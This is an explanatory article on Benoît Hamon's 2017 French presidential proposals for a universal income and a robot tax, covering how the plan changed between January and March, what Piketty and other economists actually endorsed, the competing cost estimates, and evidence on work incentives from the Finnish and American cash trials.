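# Economists on Benoît Hamon's universal income and robot tax

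## What did Benoît Hamon propose in 2017?

Benoît Hamon, the French Socialist Party's candidate in the presidential election of April and May 2017, campaigned on a universal income (*revenu universel d'existence*) and a tax on robots. Hamon, then 49, had served as junior minister for the social economy and, for five months in 2014, as education minister, before he fell out with President François Hollande's government over economic policy and joined its critics inside the party. He came first in the Socialist primary on 22 January 2017 with 36.5% of the vote, and a week later he beat the former prime minister Manuel Valls in the runoff with 58.7%. He took 6.36% in the first round of the presidential election on 23 April, and Emmanuel Macron went on to win. No government had to turn either proposal into law, which is partly why some of their details stayed unsettled.

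Hamon based both proposals on his belief that automation would make jobs scarce. The political scientist Susan Milner, in *Universal basic income and a tax on robots*, written between the two rounds of the primary, summed up his premise as fewer jobs in future and less protection for workers. Forecasts of job losses varied widely at the time. The universal income would support people as jobs disappeared, and the robot tax would help to pay for it. The think tank Renaissance Numérique described this link in *Le programme numérique du Parti socialiste*, its February 2017 summary of his digital policies. When a machine replaces a worker, Hamon argued, most of the wealth it creates goes to shareholders, so the state should tax that wealth and spend it first on measures such as the universal income. His other answers to automation included shorter working hours and a veto for employee representatives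 over robotisation in companies with more than 2,000 staff.

Hamon also had reasons for the income that did not depend on his forecast about robots. He wanted to end severe poverty and to change how much of their lives people gave to paid work. In *Mon projet*, a plain-language edition of his programme, Hamon (2017) told voters that the income would let them cut their hours in a hard job, take work they liked at lower pay, or spend more time with their children.

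### The benefits France already had

Hamon was proposing to rebuild part of an existing system, and three French abbreviations and names come up constantly in the debate about it.

In 2017 a full-time worker on the SMIC, the legal minimum wage, earned €1,480 a month gross and took home about €1,150, according to *Le revenu universel, socle d'une refondation de la protection sociale* (2017) by the Socialist MP Pierre-Alain Muet.

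The RSA (*revenu de solidarité active*) is the minimum-income benefit. It tops up a household's resources to a guaranteed level, which was €536 a month for a single person and €805 for a couple, according to the Paris policy research institute IPP (2017). It is largely closed to people under 25 and to students, so a 22-year-old with no job or income usually gets nothing.

The prime d'activité, which replaced two older schemes in January 2016, tops up low earnings. Workers have to apply for it, and Muet cited an estimate that 40% of those entitled did not. *Analyse des propositions Benoît Hamon*, a review of Hamon's primary platform by the think tank Institut Montaigne, used an estimate that only 64% of eligible people claimed the RSA. Hamon promised to pay the new income automatically to address this low take-up.

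Top-ups of this kind shrink as earnings rise. The withdrawal rate is how much the payment falls for each extra euro of income. For the prime d'activité, IPP gave a rate of 38% on earnings, falling to 18% for earnings between 50% and 80% of the SMIC. At the higher rate, a worker who earned another €100 lost €38 of benefit.

### January: everyone, eventually

During the primary Hamon described a reform in three steps, which Institut Montaigne quoted from his campaign website. First, the state would raise the RSA by about 10% to €600 a month, pay it automatically to everyone entitled to it, and pay the same sum to all 18- to 25-year-olds whatever their means. It would then extend the income to the whole population. Eventually it would raise the amount to €750 a month for every adult, whatever their income. Most people who called the plan utopian or ruinous had this full version in mind.

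In January, on the night of the first round, *Le Monde* reported that the full version would come only after a citizens' conference and not necessarily before 2022, the end of the presidential term. It also reported that Hamon had changed the terms several times in the last days before the vote, and it gave 2018 as the starting date, while his website gave 2017. The article survives in a rough machine translation, French Fresh News' *The key points of the program of Benoît Hamon* (2017).

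The middle step was vague too. Hamon did not rule out a means test when he extended the €600 to other adults, and he mentioned an income ceiling of €2,000, to be settled in light of the results for young people. This probably explains why observers in the same fortnight described different policies. Milner wrote of a means-tested €600 that might rise to €750. A few days later the news site Quartz listed €750 a month for all citizens over 18 among the policies that had won Hamon the nomination. Each described part of the plan, but not the step he intended to take first.

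The first step of the January plan would have benefited two groups. People already entitled to the RSA would have received somewhat more, without having to apply, and young adults would have received €600 with no conditions. A 30-year-old working full time on the SMIC would have had to wait for the second step.

### March: a top-up for the low-paid

In late January a group of researchers that included the economists Thomas Piketty and Julia Cagé published an appeal in support of the universal income, and Cagé became Hamon's economic adviser. On 9 March, on the France 2 television programme *L'Émission politique*, Hamon presented a revised first step. Basic Income News' *Benoît Hamon dilutes basic income proposal* (2017) describes the change. Young people would now face a means test like everyone else, but the payment would reach workers of any age below retirement. Anyone with a net wage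 of up to 1.9 times the SMIC, or about €2,165 a month, would gain something, and people with no income would get the full €600.

Madec and Timbeau, two economists at the OFCE research centre in Paris, wrote the rule for a single adult as a formula:

*monthly payment = €600 − 0.274 × gross monthly resources*

A person with no income receives €600. A full-time worker on the SMIC, who earns €1,480 gross, receives €600 minus about €406, or roughly €194. The payment reaches zero at around €2,190 gross, about 1.5 times the SMIC. The promised gain continues up to 1.9 times the SMIC because of lower income tax. Between those two levels the formula turns negative, so the person owes tax, but less than under the existing rules. At 1.9 times the SMIC, about €2,800 gross, the two tax bills are equal, and above that point nothing changes.

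Hamon published worked examples, and they match the formula almost to the euro:

| Situation | Net monthly income before | After | Promised gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student working one day a week | €231 | €749 | €518 | €519 |
| Farmer or childminder on half the SMIC | €576 | €973 | €397 | €397 |
| Couple, both on the SMIC | €2,304 | €2,694 | €390 | €389 |

The "before" column includes only wages. The new income would replace both the RSA and the prime d'activité, so a worker who already claimed the prime d'activité would have gained less than the table shows.

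Basic Income News, drawing on an analysis by the French Movement for Basic Income (MFRB), reported that the payment would fall by 28 cents for each euro earned. That figure assumes a straight-line decline from €600 to zero at €2,165 of net pay, whereas the formula's 27.4% rate applies to gross resources, which works out to about 35 cents per euro of take-home pay. At 28 cents per net euro, a full-time worker on the SMIC would gain nearly €280. Hamon promised about €195, so he was using the gross rule.

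Muet described how the universal income would be paid through payslips. France was due to start collecting income tax directly from wages in 2018, which would put an income-tax line on every payslip. A line for "universal income net of income tax" would replace it, adding to the pay of low earners and subtracting from the pay of higher earners. Salaried workers would not need to apply.

The first-stage version excluded pensioners. It also required young adults to leave their parents' tax household before they could receive anything. This affected most 18- to 24-year-olds, because they were still on a parent's tax return. Married couples could keep filing jointly; the state then applied the formula to half their combined resources and paid the result twice. AMD 35's *Le revenu universel* (2017), a briefing note for a discussion evening in Rennes, put the number of people covered at 19 million.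 The note, dated 27 April, four days after Hamon's defeat, still mixed the two plans, combining March's limit of 1.9 SMIC with January's unconditional payment to the young.

"Dilution" describes the change in principle better than the change in coverage. Nicole Teke of the MFRB regretted that Hamon was now concentrating on a first step that was not a basic income, since a basic income has to be universal, individual and unconditional. A 22-year-old earning €3,000 a month would no longer get the €600 offered in the January plan, but a 30-year-old on the SMIC would now gain from the start instead of waiting for step two.

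Hamon postponed the full version. *Mon projet* still promised that, after an evaluation of the first stage, all French people, including pensioners, would gradually receive the income, and that it would rise to €750. He compared the process to building the social security system, which also took years. He gave no date for the later steps but said a conference would set their timetable.

### What a costing counts

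Estimates of the annual cost ranged from tens to hundreds of billions of euros. Much of that spread came from pricing different versions of the proposal, and some came from differences in what was counted. Gross cost is everything the state pays out, while net cost subtracts the benefits and tax reliefs that the payment replaces. For the first-stage version, this means subtracting the money already spent on the RSA and the prime d'activité. An assumption about whether the payment replaces family benefits, for example, can therefore change an estimate a lot even when the payment stays the same.

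Most of the published figures were also static estimates, which assume that people don't change how much they work or how they arrange their household. They don't account for people cutting their hours because of the €600 or taking a job because it now pays better, or for couples switching from joint to separate taxation to collect more.

### The robot tax

The robot tax, as Hamon first described it, was a charge on firms' value added rather than on robots specifically. His campaign website, as translated in VICE's *A French Presidential Candidate Wants to Tax Robots to Save Human Workers* shortly after the primary, proposed applying "the social contributions on the whole of the added value" and no longer on work alone. Social contributions are the charges, mainly on wages, that finance French social insurance. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, which leaves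 the money for wages, profits and taxes.

Suppose a manufacturer sells €10 million of goods a year, buys €4 million of parts and services, and pays €4 million in wages. Its value added is €6 million. It then automates a production line and cuts its wage bill to €3 million, with sales and purchases unchanged. If the firm pays contributions on wages, the base for them drops by a quarter. If it pays them on value added, the base stays at €6 million, so the firm saves no contributions by replacing people. This method requires no definition of a robot and no count of the workers replaced. But it would also apply to every profitable business that had never bought a machine, because profits are part of value added whatever produced them.

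Hamon wavered on this design. In the February wording recorded by Renaissance Numérique, social contributions had become one example of how the state might tax the wealth that robots create. By the spring he was promising a "social contribution on robots", with an exemption for firms whose workforce grew as they automated. This was a different kind of tax, and to apply it officials would have to decide which firms were automating and compare their staff numbers over some period.

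The planned use of the robot tax revenue also changed. In the winter, the tax was to pay first for the universal income. In the spring programme, it was to finance a Work Transition Fund, which was meant to create as many jobs as automation destroyed and retrain employees for them. *Mon projet* likewise described a tax on robots to finance new jobs. Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon*, a summary of the spring platform, said the revenue would go partly to retraining and partly to the universal income, so the two proposals may still have been linked. But Hamon's own texts are better evidence, and in them the tax had become mainly a jobs policy. According to Institut Montaigne, part of the income's funding would also come from half the money then going to the CICE, a tax credit for employers.

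None of these wordings included a rate or settled whether contributions on wages would fall when the base widened to value added. That choice would determine whether the change raised new money or mostly shifted the burden from firms with large payrolls to firms with large profits. VICE asked whether software counted as a robot and how anyone would measure the value that a single machine adds. Institut Montaigne left the tax out of its revenue estimates because Hamon had not specified how to calculate it. He also did not explain how the exemption would treat a company that automated its factory and, in the same year, hired a larger number of people to drive its vans.

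## Which economists backed the universal income, and what exactly did they support?

On 25 January 2017, four days before the Socialist runoff between Hamon and Valls, ten researchers published an appeal in *Le Monde* titled "Pour un revenu universel crédible et audacieux" (for a credible and bold universal income). Most of the attention went to Piketty, already famous for *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, and Dominique Méda, a philosopher and sociologist who had studied work for about twenty years. Antoine Bozio, Thomas Breda and Lucas Chancel signed from the Paris School of Economics, where Piketty also taught. The others were Julia Cagé of Sciences Po, Élise Huillery of Paris-Dauphine, Camille Landais of the London School of Economics, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and Tancrède Voituriez of IDDRI, a sustainable development institute.

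The ten researchers argued that critics who put the cost at €300–400 billion had misread Hamon, that young people needed support, and that low pay should rise automatically. They had in mind a supplement to low earnings. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017), who edited the journal *Multitudes* and wanted an unconditional income themselves, noticed this straight away. In *Les clés d'un nouveau modèle social*, they observed that the researchers were proposing more a top-up, paid as automatically and universally as possible, than an allowance with no conditions.

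### The disputed €300 billion

The large figure assumes a monthly payment to 50 million adults, which would cost €300 billion a year at €500 each and €360 billion at €600. The signatories replied that Hamon had never promised such payments. According to them, he had said that the new system might be means-tested and might cover only wages below €2,000, with different amounts for different people.

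This was a fair description of the middle step of the January plan, but not of the other two. BIEN, the international basic income network behind Basic Income News, objected that Hamon's first step was an unconditional payment to 18- to 25-year-olds and that he still hoped to reach a full basic income eventually. Harribey, Jeffers and colleagues (2017) say in *Note sur le revenu d'existence universel*, a critical paper for the campaign group Attac, that Hamon himself put the cost of the full version at €300 billion a year. They thought it was closer to €450 billion, the cost of paying 50 million adults €750 a month. So critics had not invented the €300 billion figure, but they were wrong if they presented it as the cost for the next five years, because Hamon had set no date for the full version.

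The appeal the ten signed fits Hamon's March plan much better than his plan at the time. The March plan applied a means test at every age, with a ceiling close to the €2,000 the signatories had mentioned. In the meantime Cagé, an assistant professor who was married to Piketty and whose research was mainly on the media and political economy, had become Hamon's chief economist. The economists probably influenced the revision, though the order of events doesn't prove it. Hamon was also under attack over the cost, and in late February Harribey and colleagues already had the impression that he had quietly changed the plan in response.

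### Piketty before the appeal

Six weeks earlier, Piketty had sounded sceptical. In "Basic income or fair wage?", a *Le Monde* column of 13 December 2016, he welcomed the French consensus that everyone should have a minimum income. But he thought a debate about whether it should be €530 or €800 a month did not address the real issues and expressed "social justice on the cheap".

He wanted a fair wage, and he thought this required changes well beyond the benefit system. He argued that the state should spend more on the schools and universities that poorer students attend, and that employees should have a say on company boards, as in Sweden and Germany, where they hold between a third and a half of the votes. He also called for an annual progressive tax on property and a steeply progressive income tax, pointing out that the top American rate had averaged 82% between 1930 and 1980. He discussed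 basic income at the very end, as a matter of how to collect tax. Once employers deducted income tax from wages, the state could use the same payslip to pay low earners what it owed them.

Those closing paragraphs already contain much of the January appeal. In December, Piketty wrote that he had difficulty understanding people who wanted to pay €500 a month to someone earning €2,000 and then take the same sum back in tax. In January, he and the other signatories said the same about paying €600 to people on €2,000 or €5,000. He had not become a supporter of basic income in between. He still wanted the payslip measure, and he now supported it under Hamon's name for it. He did give it more importance, since the signatories wrote that a universal income could help to rebuild the whole French social model.

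Piketty's views were mixed enough for both sides to use, and the day after the appeal *Le Monde* reported that Valls and Hamon were each citing him in support. BIEN had noted in its report on the December column that, in an earlier interview, he liked basic income as a way to pay for access to basic goods but was sceptical of it as a substitute for them.

### How the payslip top-up would work

Piketty's example in December was a full-time employee on the SMIC, whose gross wage was then €1,460 a month. Ther employee paid €310 of this in social contributions and the CSG, a levy on income that helps finance social insurance, which left €1,150. The employee could then apply for the prime d'activité and, several months later, receive about €130 a month, for a total of €1,280.

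He proposed cutting the deduction instead. If the employer withheld €180 rather than €310, the employee would take home the same €1,280 straight away, without filling in a form. The state would collect €130 less in contributions and pay €130 less in benefit.

An employee who already claimed the prime d'activité would get the money sooner but wouldn't get any more of it. The scheme would still cost the state more, because it would also pay people who are entitled to the benefit but don't claim it. Suppose 100 workers are each entitled to €130 a month and 40 of them never apply, which is the share Muet cited. The state currently pays the other 60 a total of €7,800 a month. Paying all 100 automatically would cost €13,000, two-thirds more.

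Households also pose a difficulty, because the prime d'activité depends on the resources of the whole household, while an employer sees only one wage. A shop assistant on the SMIC who is married to a surgeon gets no prime d'activité, but would gain €130 from a lower deduction for everyone on the SMIC unless the tax office told the employer to withhold more.

Hamon's March plan would have paid a larger sum in the same way. A full-time worker on the SMIC would have received €194 a month, but one who already received the €130 would have gained only about €64.

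For lower earners, though, the deductions from gross pay were smaller than the promised payment. Someone on half the SMIC earned about €740 gross and took home €576, a difference of €164, but Hamon promised this person an extra €397. The employer would have had to pay €233 more than the gross wage and recover it from the state. People without a job have no payslip through which to receive the money.

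### Was it universal?

On the day of the appeal, the business newspaper *La Tribune* reported that Piketty was backing a universal income that wasn't universal. Cagé replied on Twitter that the economists had written in support of the universal income and Hamon, and that the newspaper had printed the opposite.

Piketty began his post of 30 January, excerpted in Mike Norman Economics' *Is our basic income really universal?* (2017), with readers' question of how an income could be universal if people didn't all receive the same monthly sum. He called the question legitimate.

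In response, he proposed two methods of payment. Stable employees would get a top-up on their payslip. A public agency would pay an allowance to people who had no job, worked very few hours, or divided their work between several small employers or clients. He saw no other way to reach them. He preferred to use a payslip where there was one, partly because it tied the income to the idea of a fair wage. He also doubted that a separate payment to everybody would be as simple and automatic as its supporters expected.

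This did not satisfy the MFRB, whose definition of a basic income rules out any means test. Nicole Teke told BIEN that a two-speed system, with one method for people in stable jobs and another for people in unstable jobs and the unemployed, would polarise the labour market further. She also thought Piketty had missed the main purpose of a basic income, which was to emancipate people, because he was looking only at how much money each person ended up with.

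Piketty had a good point about the money. An employee on €2,000 who receives €600 and pays €600 more in tax still has €2,000, so if only final incomes matter, the state has no reason to pay out the €600 and then tax it back.

The two systems differ when an employee loses the job. Under the MFRB's system, the former employee keeps receiving the €600 and stops paying the extra tax. Under Piketty's, any top-up ends with the payslip, and the former employee has to register with the agency. If that takes three months, Piketty has recreated the delay he disliked in the prime d'activité. Good payroll data might shorten the wait, but the people most exposed to the delay would still be those who move in and out of work, for whom a guaranteed income matters most.

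The economists used "universal" to mean that a guarantee covered everybody, not that everybody got a payment, as the MFRB used it. Their scheme was closer to what Milton Friedman called a negative income tax, in which the state pays people whose income is below a threshold and taxes people above it. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang, who also supported an unconditional income, minded this less than Teke did. They thought the appeal strengthened the principle of a universal income even though the scheme was conditional. They were more worried about the amount. They wanted it to be near the net minimum wage, €1,100 to €1,200 a month, and doubted that the RSA increased by a quarter could make anyone independent.

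Harribey and colleagues, the critics from Attac, instead wanted better minimum benefits, paid automatically, together with a policy of full employment. They feared that many employers would use a basic income to lower wages or get around the SMIC. They were writing about basic income in general, but the worry applies to Piketty's version too. The €130 on the payslip comes from the state and the employer pays no more than before, so calling the result a fair wage gives the employer too much credit. The SMIC would stop a firm from cutting its lowest hourly rate, but the firm would not have to give a rise to someone just above the minimum whose take-home pay had already gone up at public expense.

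The argument continued into the spring. CEPREMAP's *Le revenu universel, entre utopie et pratiques* (2017), the programme for a Paris conference on 6 April, lists Cagé on the same panel as Jean-Éric Hyafil, who had written the MFRB's reply to Piketty. Piketty was scheduled to comment on new simulations by Bozio's institute, the IPP. In their slides for that session, *Vers un revenu de base*, Ben Jelloul, Bozio and colleagues (2017) presented the universal income as a philosophical and social choice as well as an economic one, and set out to estimate what different versions would cost and who would gain. Bozio had signed the appeal, but these simulations were not an endorsement of Hamon's plan.

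### Different forecasts, and silence on robots

Daniel Cohen, who ran the economics department at the École normale supérieure, was not one of the ten. He defended the universal income separately in *L'Obs* on 4 February, under a headline denying that it was a right to idleness. According to Kyrou and Moulier Boutang, he argued that the income would give workers a social guarantee that the productive world no longer offered them, at a time when the digital revolution was creating far fewer jobs than automation was destroying. Hamon similarly expected digital technology to "make work increasingly rare" (quoted in *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future*, 2017).

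Piketty disagreed with that forecast. According to BIEN, he believed automation and "Uberisation" would change working life less than others suggested, which was one reason he preferred the payslip. If most people keep working for one employer at a time, a payslip top-up reaches most of them. If jobs disappear or break up into small contracts, more people have to rely on the agency and Piketty's preferred method reaches fewer. Someone who accepts Cohen's forecast therefore has a good reason to prefer the MFRB's design to Piketty's.

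Piketty's argument concerned low-paid workers who were failing to claim the prime d'activité in 2017, a problem that existed with or without robots. Hamon therefore could not cite him in support of his own claim about the future of work, and evidence that robots aren't destroying jobs does not refute Piketty.

The appeal supports the universal income but doesn't mention the robot tax, so signing it did not amount to supporting the tax. When Kyrou and Moulier Boutang listed people who would finance a basic income by taxing capital and robots, they named Jean-Marie Monnier, Carlo Vercellone and Paul Jorion, among others, but none of the appeal's ten signatories. In December, Piketty had called for taxes on large properties and high incomes, whether or not a machine had produced them. Cagé worked for a candidate who promised a robot tax, but it is unclear whether she or any other signatory ever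 argued for one in public.

Piketty later became friendlier to the term "basic income" without making it a higher priority. In Le Monde's 2021 interview *La solution la plus simple pour diffuser la richesse est l'héritage*, he called for redistribution based on a basic income, a job guarantee and, above all, an inheritance for everyone. This was consistent with his December 2016 column, in which he treated the ownership of wealth as more important than the level of a minimum income. Cagé's best-known campaign after 2017 was about media ownership, and it is harder to tell whether she changed her mind about the universal income.

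## What would the universal income have cost, and would people have worked less?

Published estimates of the annual cost ranged from about €30 billion to €480 billion. They differed mostly because some were for a payment to every adult in France, while others were for a top-up for people on low incomes.

Political leanings explain less of the variation in the estimates. *Analyse du programme économique de Benoît Hamon*, a hostile review by the pro-business think tank Fondation Concorde, called his measures counterproductive or utopian. Institut Montaigne, which large companies help to finance, also leans towards free markets. The OFCE has a Keynesian reputation, and the IPP is an academic institute whose director, Bozio, had signed the January appeal. Yet the highest figure came from *Le revenu universel*, by the OFCE economists Allègre and Sterdyniak (2016), who wanted easier access to the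 RSA and a right to a job instead of a universal income. Institut Montaigne's figure was modest, and the institute described it as consistent with Hamon's assumptions.

| Source | Payment priced | Annual cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allègre and Sterdyniak | €785 per adult, with other rates for children, pensioners and disabled people | €480bn | Net |
| Fondation Concorde | Full version, €750 for every adult | €473bn | Gross |
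| Madec and Timbeau | First stage, including all 18- to 24-year-olds | €49bn | Net |
| Ben Jelloul and colleagues | First stage, including all 18- to 24-year-olds | €42bn | Net |
| Institut Montaigne | First stage, without young people on their parents' tax returns | €39bn | New spending |
| Madec and Timbeau | First stage, without young people on their parents' tax returns | €30bn | Net |

### The hundreds of billions

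Fondation Concorde's €473 billion is the cost of paying about 52.6 million adults €750 a month, calculated the same way as the €360 billion for paying 50 million adults €600 a month. The foundation's figure equals 22% of GDP, with nothing subtracted for the benefits that the payment would replace.

Gross figures of this size are correct but easy to misread. Suppose the state pays everyone €600 and raises income tax by 30 percentage points. Someone who earns €1,000 receives €600, pays €300 more in tax and ends up €300 better off. A means-tested benefit of €600 that shrinks by 30 cents for each euro earned would also leave this person €300 better off, with far less money passing through the budget. Allègre (2017) pointed out in *Revenus universels* that a universal income with a matching income tax can be financially equivalent to the RSA.

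The €480 billion is a net cost, but for a different plan from Hamon's. Allègre and Sterdyniak calculated what a universal income would have to pay so that nobody on existing minimum benefits lost money. They arrived at €785 a month per adult, €1,100 for disabled people and the over-65s, and €315 per child. This would cost €588 billion, or about €480 billion after savings on other benefits. Two days before the Socialist runoff, *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future*, an article by the news agency AFP about Hamon's €750, gave the €480 billion as the cost of a universal basic income.

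Hamon's financing for the full version was weak. Harribey and colleagues listed the sources he proposed for his €300 billion: €94 billion from merging minimum, housing and family benefits, €24 billion from taxing couples separately, €84 billion from closing tax reliefs and €80 billion from fighting tax evasion and avoidance. These add up to €282 billion, short of the group's €450 billion estimate. By the spring, according to Institut Montaigne, his programme included €11 billion from fighting evasion and avoidance, down from €80 billion.

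### Pricing the first stage

Estimates for the "first stage" may not all refer to the same plan. Fondation Concorde's figure of €45 billion was for the January version, which combined a 10% rise in the RSA with an allowance for six million young people. At €600 a month each, the allowance alone would cost about €43 billion a year.

Madec and Timbeau estimated the cost of the March plan by applying its formula to survey and tax data on French households. They found that 11.6 million households would benefit by an average of €4,400 a year, at a gross cost of about €51 billion. They then subtracted €15 billion for the RSA and the prime d'activité, which the new income would replace. They subtracted another €6 billion by assuming that housing benefit, family allowances and similar payments would count as income in the formula, though Hamon had not settled how the new income would interact with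 these benefits. This left a net cost of €30 billion.

The €30 billion leaves out most young adults. Of the 5.2 million people aged 18 to 24, only 1.7 million filed their own tax returns. If the other 3.5 million each received the full €7,200 a year, the gross cost would rise by €25 billion. Their parents would lose tax relief worth up to €5.2 billion, and housing benefit and student grants would reduce the payments a little further, bringing the total to about €49 billion. This calculation overstates the payments, because some of these young people have earnings and would receive less than €600 a month, but it also overstates the tax saving, because it assumes that every parent currently gets the maximum relief.

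Madec and Timbeau also acknowledged that they had underestimated the cost of paying the universal income to couples, because they left out tax planning by married people. A spouse with no income could collect €7,200 a year by filing separately, so the couple would gain whenever joint filing saved them less than that.

The IPP simulation by Ben Jelloul and colleagues gives a similar order of magnitude: €33 billion gross and €19 billion net for people aged 25 and over. Of the net cost, €4.2 billion would come from paying people who don't claim their existing benefits, €7.4 billion from the higher floor and gentler treatment of other benefits, and another €7.4 billion from extending the payment further up the wage scale. Including 18- to 24-year-olds would add at least €23 billion, for a total net cost of €42 billion.

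This is below the OFCE's €49 billion, but Ben Jelloul and colleagues did not double the allowance for couples in their main simulation, whereas Madec and Timbeau did in theirs for the OFCE. Doubling it adds €14.5 billion, which brings the comparable IPP total to about €57 billion. For the plan as Hamon described it in March, €50 billion is therefore a better round number than €30 billion.

Hamon had not found enough money to pay for the income. Institut Montaigne put its cost at €39 billion and counted €10 billion to fund it, from halving the CICE. For his whole programme, the institute counted €104 billion of new annual spending and €10.8 billion of lost revenue, against €21.6 billion of new revenue and €2.5 billion of savings, which leaves a gap of about €91 billion. It excluded the €11 billion from fighting tax evasion and the robot tax because Hamon had given too little detail. Personal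 income tax raised €74 billion a year, according to Madec and Timbeau. Funding a €49 billion programme from that tax alone would mean collecting two-thirds more.

### Who would have gained

Under the formula for a single adult, the payment fell from €600 at zero income to nothing at about 1.5 times the SMIC. Workers earning between that level and 1.9 times the SMIC would have paid less income tax. A worker on €2,500 gross would have owed €85 a month, less than under the existing rules.

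Most of the money would have gone to the poorest households. Madec and Timbeau estimated that the poorest tenth would gain an average of €257 a month, adjusted for household size, which would raise their standard of living by 38%. The next tenth would gain €137. The share of people below the poverty line, which is 60% of median income, would fall from 13.4% to 8.5%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income, would fall by 0.04, to 0.26, compared with 0.25 in the European Union country where it was lowest.

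These effects are large, but Madec and Timbeau modelled no tax rise or spending cut to fund the payment. They also left out young people on their parents' tax returns and used the 2015 benefit rules, which predate the prime d'activité. Funding the payment through higher taxes on top incomes would reduce inequality further, while cutting other benefits could undo some of the fall in poverty.

Extending the income to young adults would have been less well targeted. In later simulations reported in *Revenu de base*, Ben Jelloul, Bozio and colleagues (2018) found that opening a minimum income to under-25s produced average gains in every tenth of the population, including the richest, because some of the newly eligible have well-off parents. The largest gains still went to the poorest tenth, which includes young people who live independently and are not entitled to the RSA.

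### Two reasons to work less

People with more money can afford to work fewer hours, and people who lose part of a benefit with each extra euro they earn have less to gain from working an extra hour. These effects can occur together, but they require different evidence, and critics often treated them as one.

Fondation Concorde warned that an unconditional flat payment would create an "inactivity trap", because people would give up more by looking for work. The warning is reasonable if it means that people with more money may work less. But a trap usually means a benefit that people lose when they take a job, and the full version of Hamon's income would not fall when its recipient found work. By contrast, France's former minimum income, the RMI, eventually fell by a full euro for each euro earned, so a few hours of work might bring no gain.

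The RSA on its own still had a withdrawal rate of 100%, but the prime d'activité reduced the combined rate on earnings to 38%. Hamon's rate was about 35% of take-home pay, so a single person moving from the RSA into a low-paid job would have kept slightly more of the wage than before. Ben Jelloul and colleagues calculated that tenants earning between 30% and 50% of the SMIC lost 72 cents of each extra euro, because their housing benefit was shrinking too. Hamon would have kept housing benefit separate, so his plan would have reduced this loss but not eliminated it.

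The incentive to work would have weakened for other people. A 22-year-old with no job and no benefits could have received €600 without working. Taking a job at half the SMIC would then have paid €576 but raised their income by €373, to €973. A low-paid worker who had never claimed the prime d'activité would also have been better off, but would have kept less of any additional wage.

A technician earning 1.7 times the minimum wage (SMIC) would pay less tax overall but keep less of any overtime pay. The standard income-tax rate around that level was 14%, whereas Hamon's rate of 27.4% of gross pay is equivalent to about 36% of taxable income. The inactivity-trap argument is therefore wrongly aimed at the long-term unemployed. It applies better to young adults and to workers somewhat above the minimum wage.

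Lowering the withdrawal rate would help, but it would also raise the cost. Ben Jelloul and colleagues call this the "impossibility triangle" because a government cannot raise the basic amount, improve the reward for working and cut the cost all at once. A €600 payment withdrawn at 27.4% runs out at an income of €2,190. At 20% it would run out at €3,000, and many more people would receive it. In their April 2017 simulations of a different scheme, which also absorbed housing benefit, the net cost was €15 billion when the rate rose to 50% for most earnings and €23 billion when it stayed at 38%.

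Madec and Timbeau expected the tax rate on each extra euro earned by the best-off to rise considerably if income tax financed the first stage. Allègre and Sterdyniak calculated that their much larger scheme would require raising the CSG by 35 percentage points. A tax increase that large could easily have a greater effect on work than the payment itself.

None of the costings included these responses. If recipients' gross earnings fell by €10 billion, the state would automatically pay out up to €2.7 billion more under the formula and would also lose social contributions. If more people took jobs, the cost would fall. Hamon accepted some reduction in working hours, since he had promised that people in hard jobs could work less. But somebody would have to pay for those hours, and his programme did not include an estimate of how many there would be.

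### Would it divide society?

Economists on the left had a different worry about work. In Allègre and Sterdyniak's *Revenu universel*, a summary of an October 2016 OFCE conference, Harribey warns of a divide between people with jobs and people shut out of them. Allègre similarly argues there that shortening the working week involves all employees, while a universal income could split society in two.

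Harribey and his Attac colleagues argued that even if everyone received the payment, people permanently excluded from work would still stand out because they would have no other income. A government might also decide that it no longer owed these people a job once it had paid them. The group thought women were especially at risk, since in many couples the lower earner, usually the woman, would be the one to stop working.

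This is a strong objection to Hamon's premise that work was disappearing and to the full version of the income he based on it. It is a weaker objection to the March plan, which would have topped up the wages of millions of workers, giving people in and out of work a stake in the same system. An automatic payment on the same terms for everyone might also carry less stigma than the RSA, even if living on it alone were still stigmatized.

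The disagreement depends partly on why people are out of work. Anne Eydoux, another contributor to the OFCE conference, denied that the RSA discouraged work and instead blamed a shortage of jobs. If she is right, Fondation Concorde exaggerated the risk of idleness, and a better-designed top-up would bring fewer people into employment than its supporters hoped. Governments would also have to create jobs, as Harribey wanted.

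### What cash trials found

In 2017 and 2018, Finland tested the effect of letting people keep more when they work. It paid 2,000 long-term unemployed people €560 a month, the same amount as their existing benefit, but let them keep it if they found a job. Allègre explains in *Peut-on tirer des enseignements de l’expérimentation finlandaise de revenu universel* that this increased the reward for working by up to €560 a month without changing the income of people who stayed unemployed.

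In the first year, the evaluators found no significant effect on employment. In the second, participants worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to eleven days. They also reported less stress and depression and greater life satisfaction. The employment result is hard to interpret because that year the government began cutting unemployment benefit by 5% for recipients who did not work a certain number of hours or take training. This rule covered two-thirds of the comparison group but only half of the participants. Still, six days is a small gain for such a large financial reward. Kari Hämäläinen concluded that, for some of the unemployed, neither bureaucracy nor money was the main obstacle to finding work, which supports Eydoux's view more than Fondation Concorde's.

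An American trial came closer to testing the effect of simply having more money. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In the July 2024 version of the paper, the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, participants' annual income was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's. Since they received $11,400 a year more in payments, their other income was around 13 cents lower for each extra dollar. Most of them did not stop working, but a static estimate would leave out this kind of reduction.

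Neither trial can be used to forecast the effects of a universal income in France. The participants knew the payments would stop, and people may behave differently if they are paid for life. Only a few thousand people received cash, so employers had no reason to change wages across a region. In Finland, participants who found jobs might also have taken them from people in the comparison group. Above all, nobody in either trial paid higher taxes to fund the scheme. Allègre describes financing as half of the policy, and Finnish trade unions opposed a universal income because they feared the necessary taxes would reduce the gains from working.

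In 2018, thirteen French departments commissioned Ben Jelloul and colleagues to help them plan a better trial. The researchers costed a design with 40,000 people drawn at random from the whole population, half under the new rules and half under the old ones. Their simplest version, with a floor of €461 a month for a single person and eligibility from 18, would have cost €4.8 million a year to test and €16.2 billion to introduce nationally. The trial would have shown how students and people with jobs responded, which Finland's trial could not. But the researchers left the tax system unchanged, because changing participants' taxes would have made the trial much harder to run.

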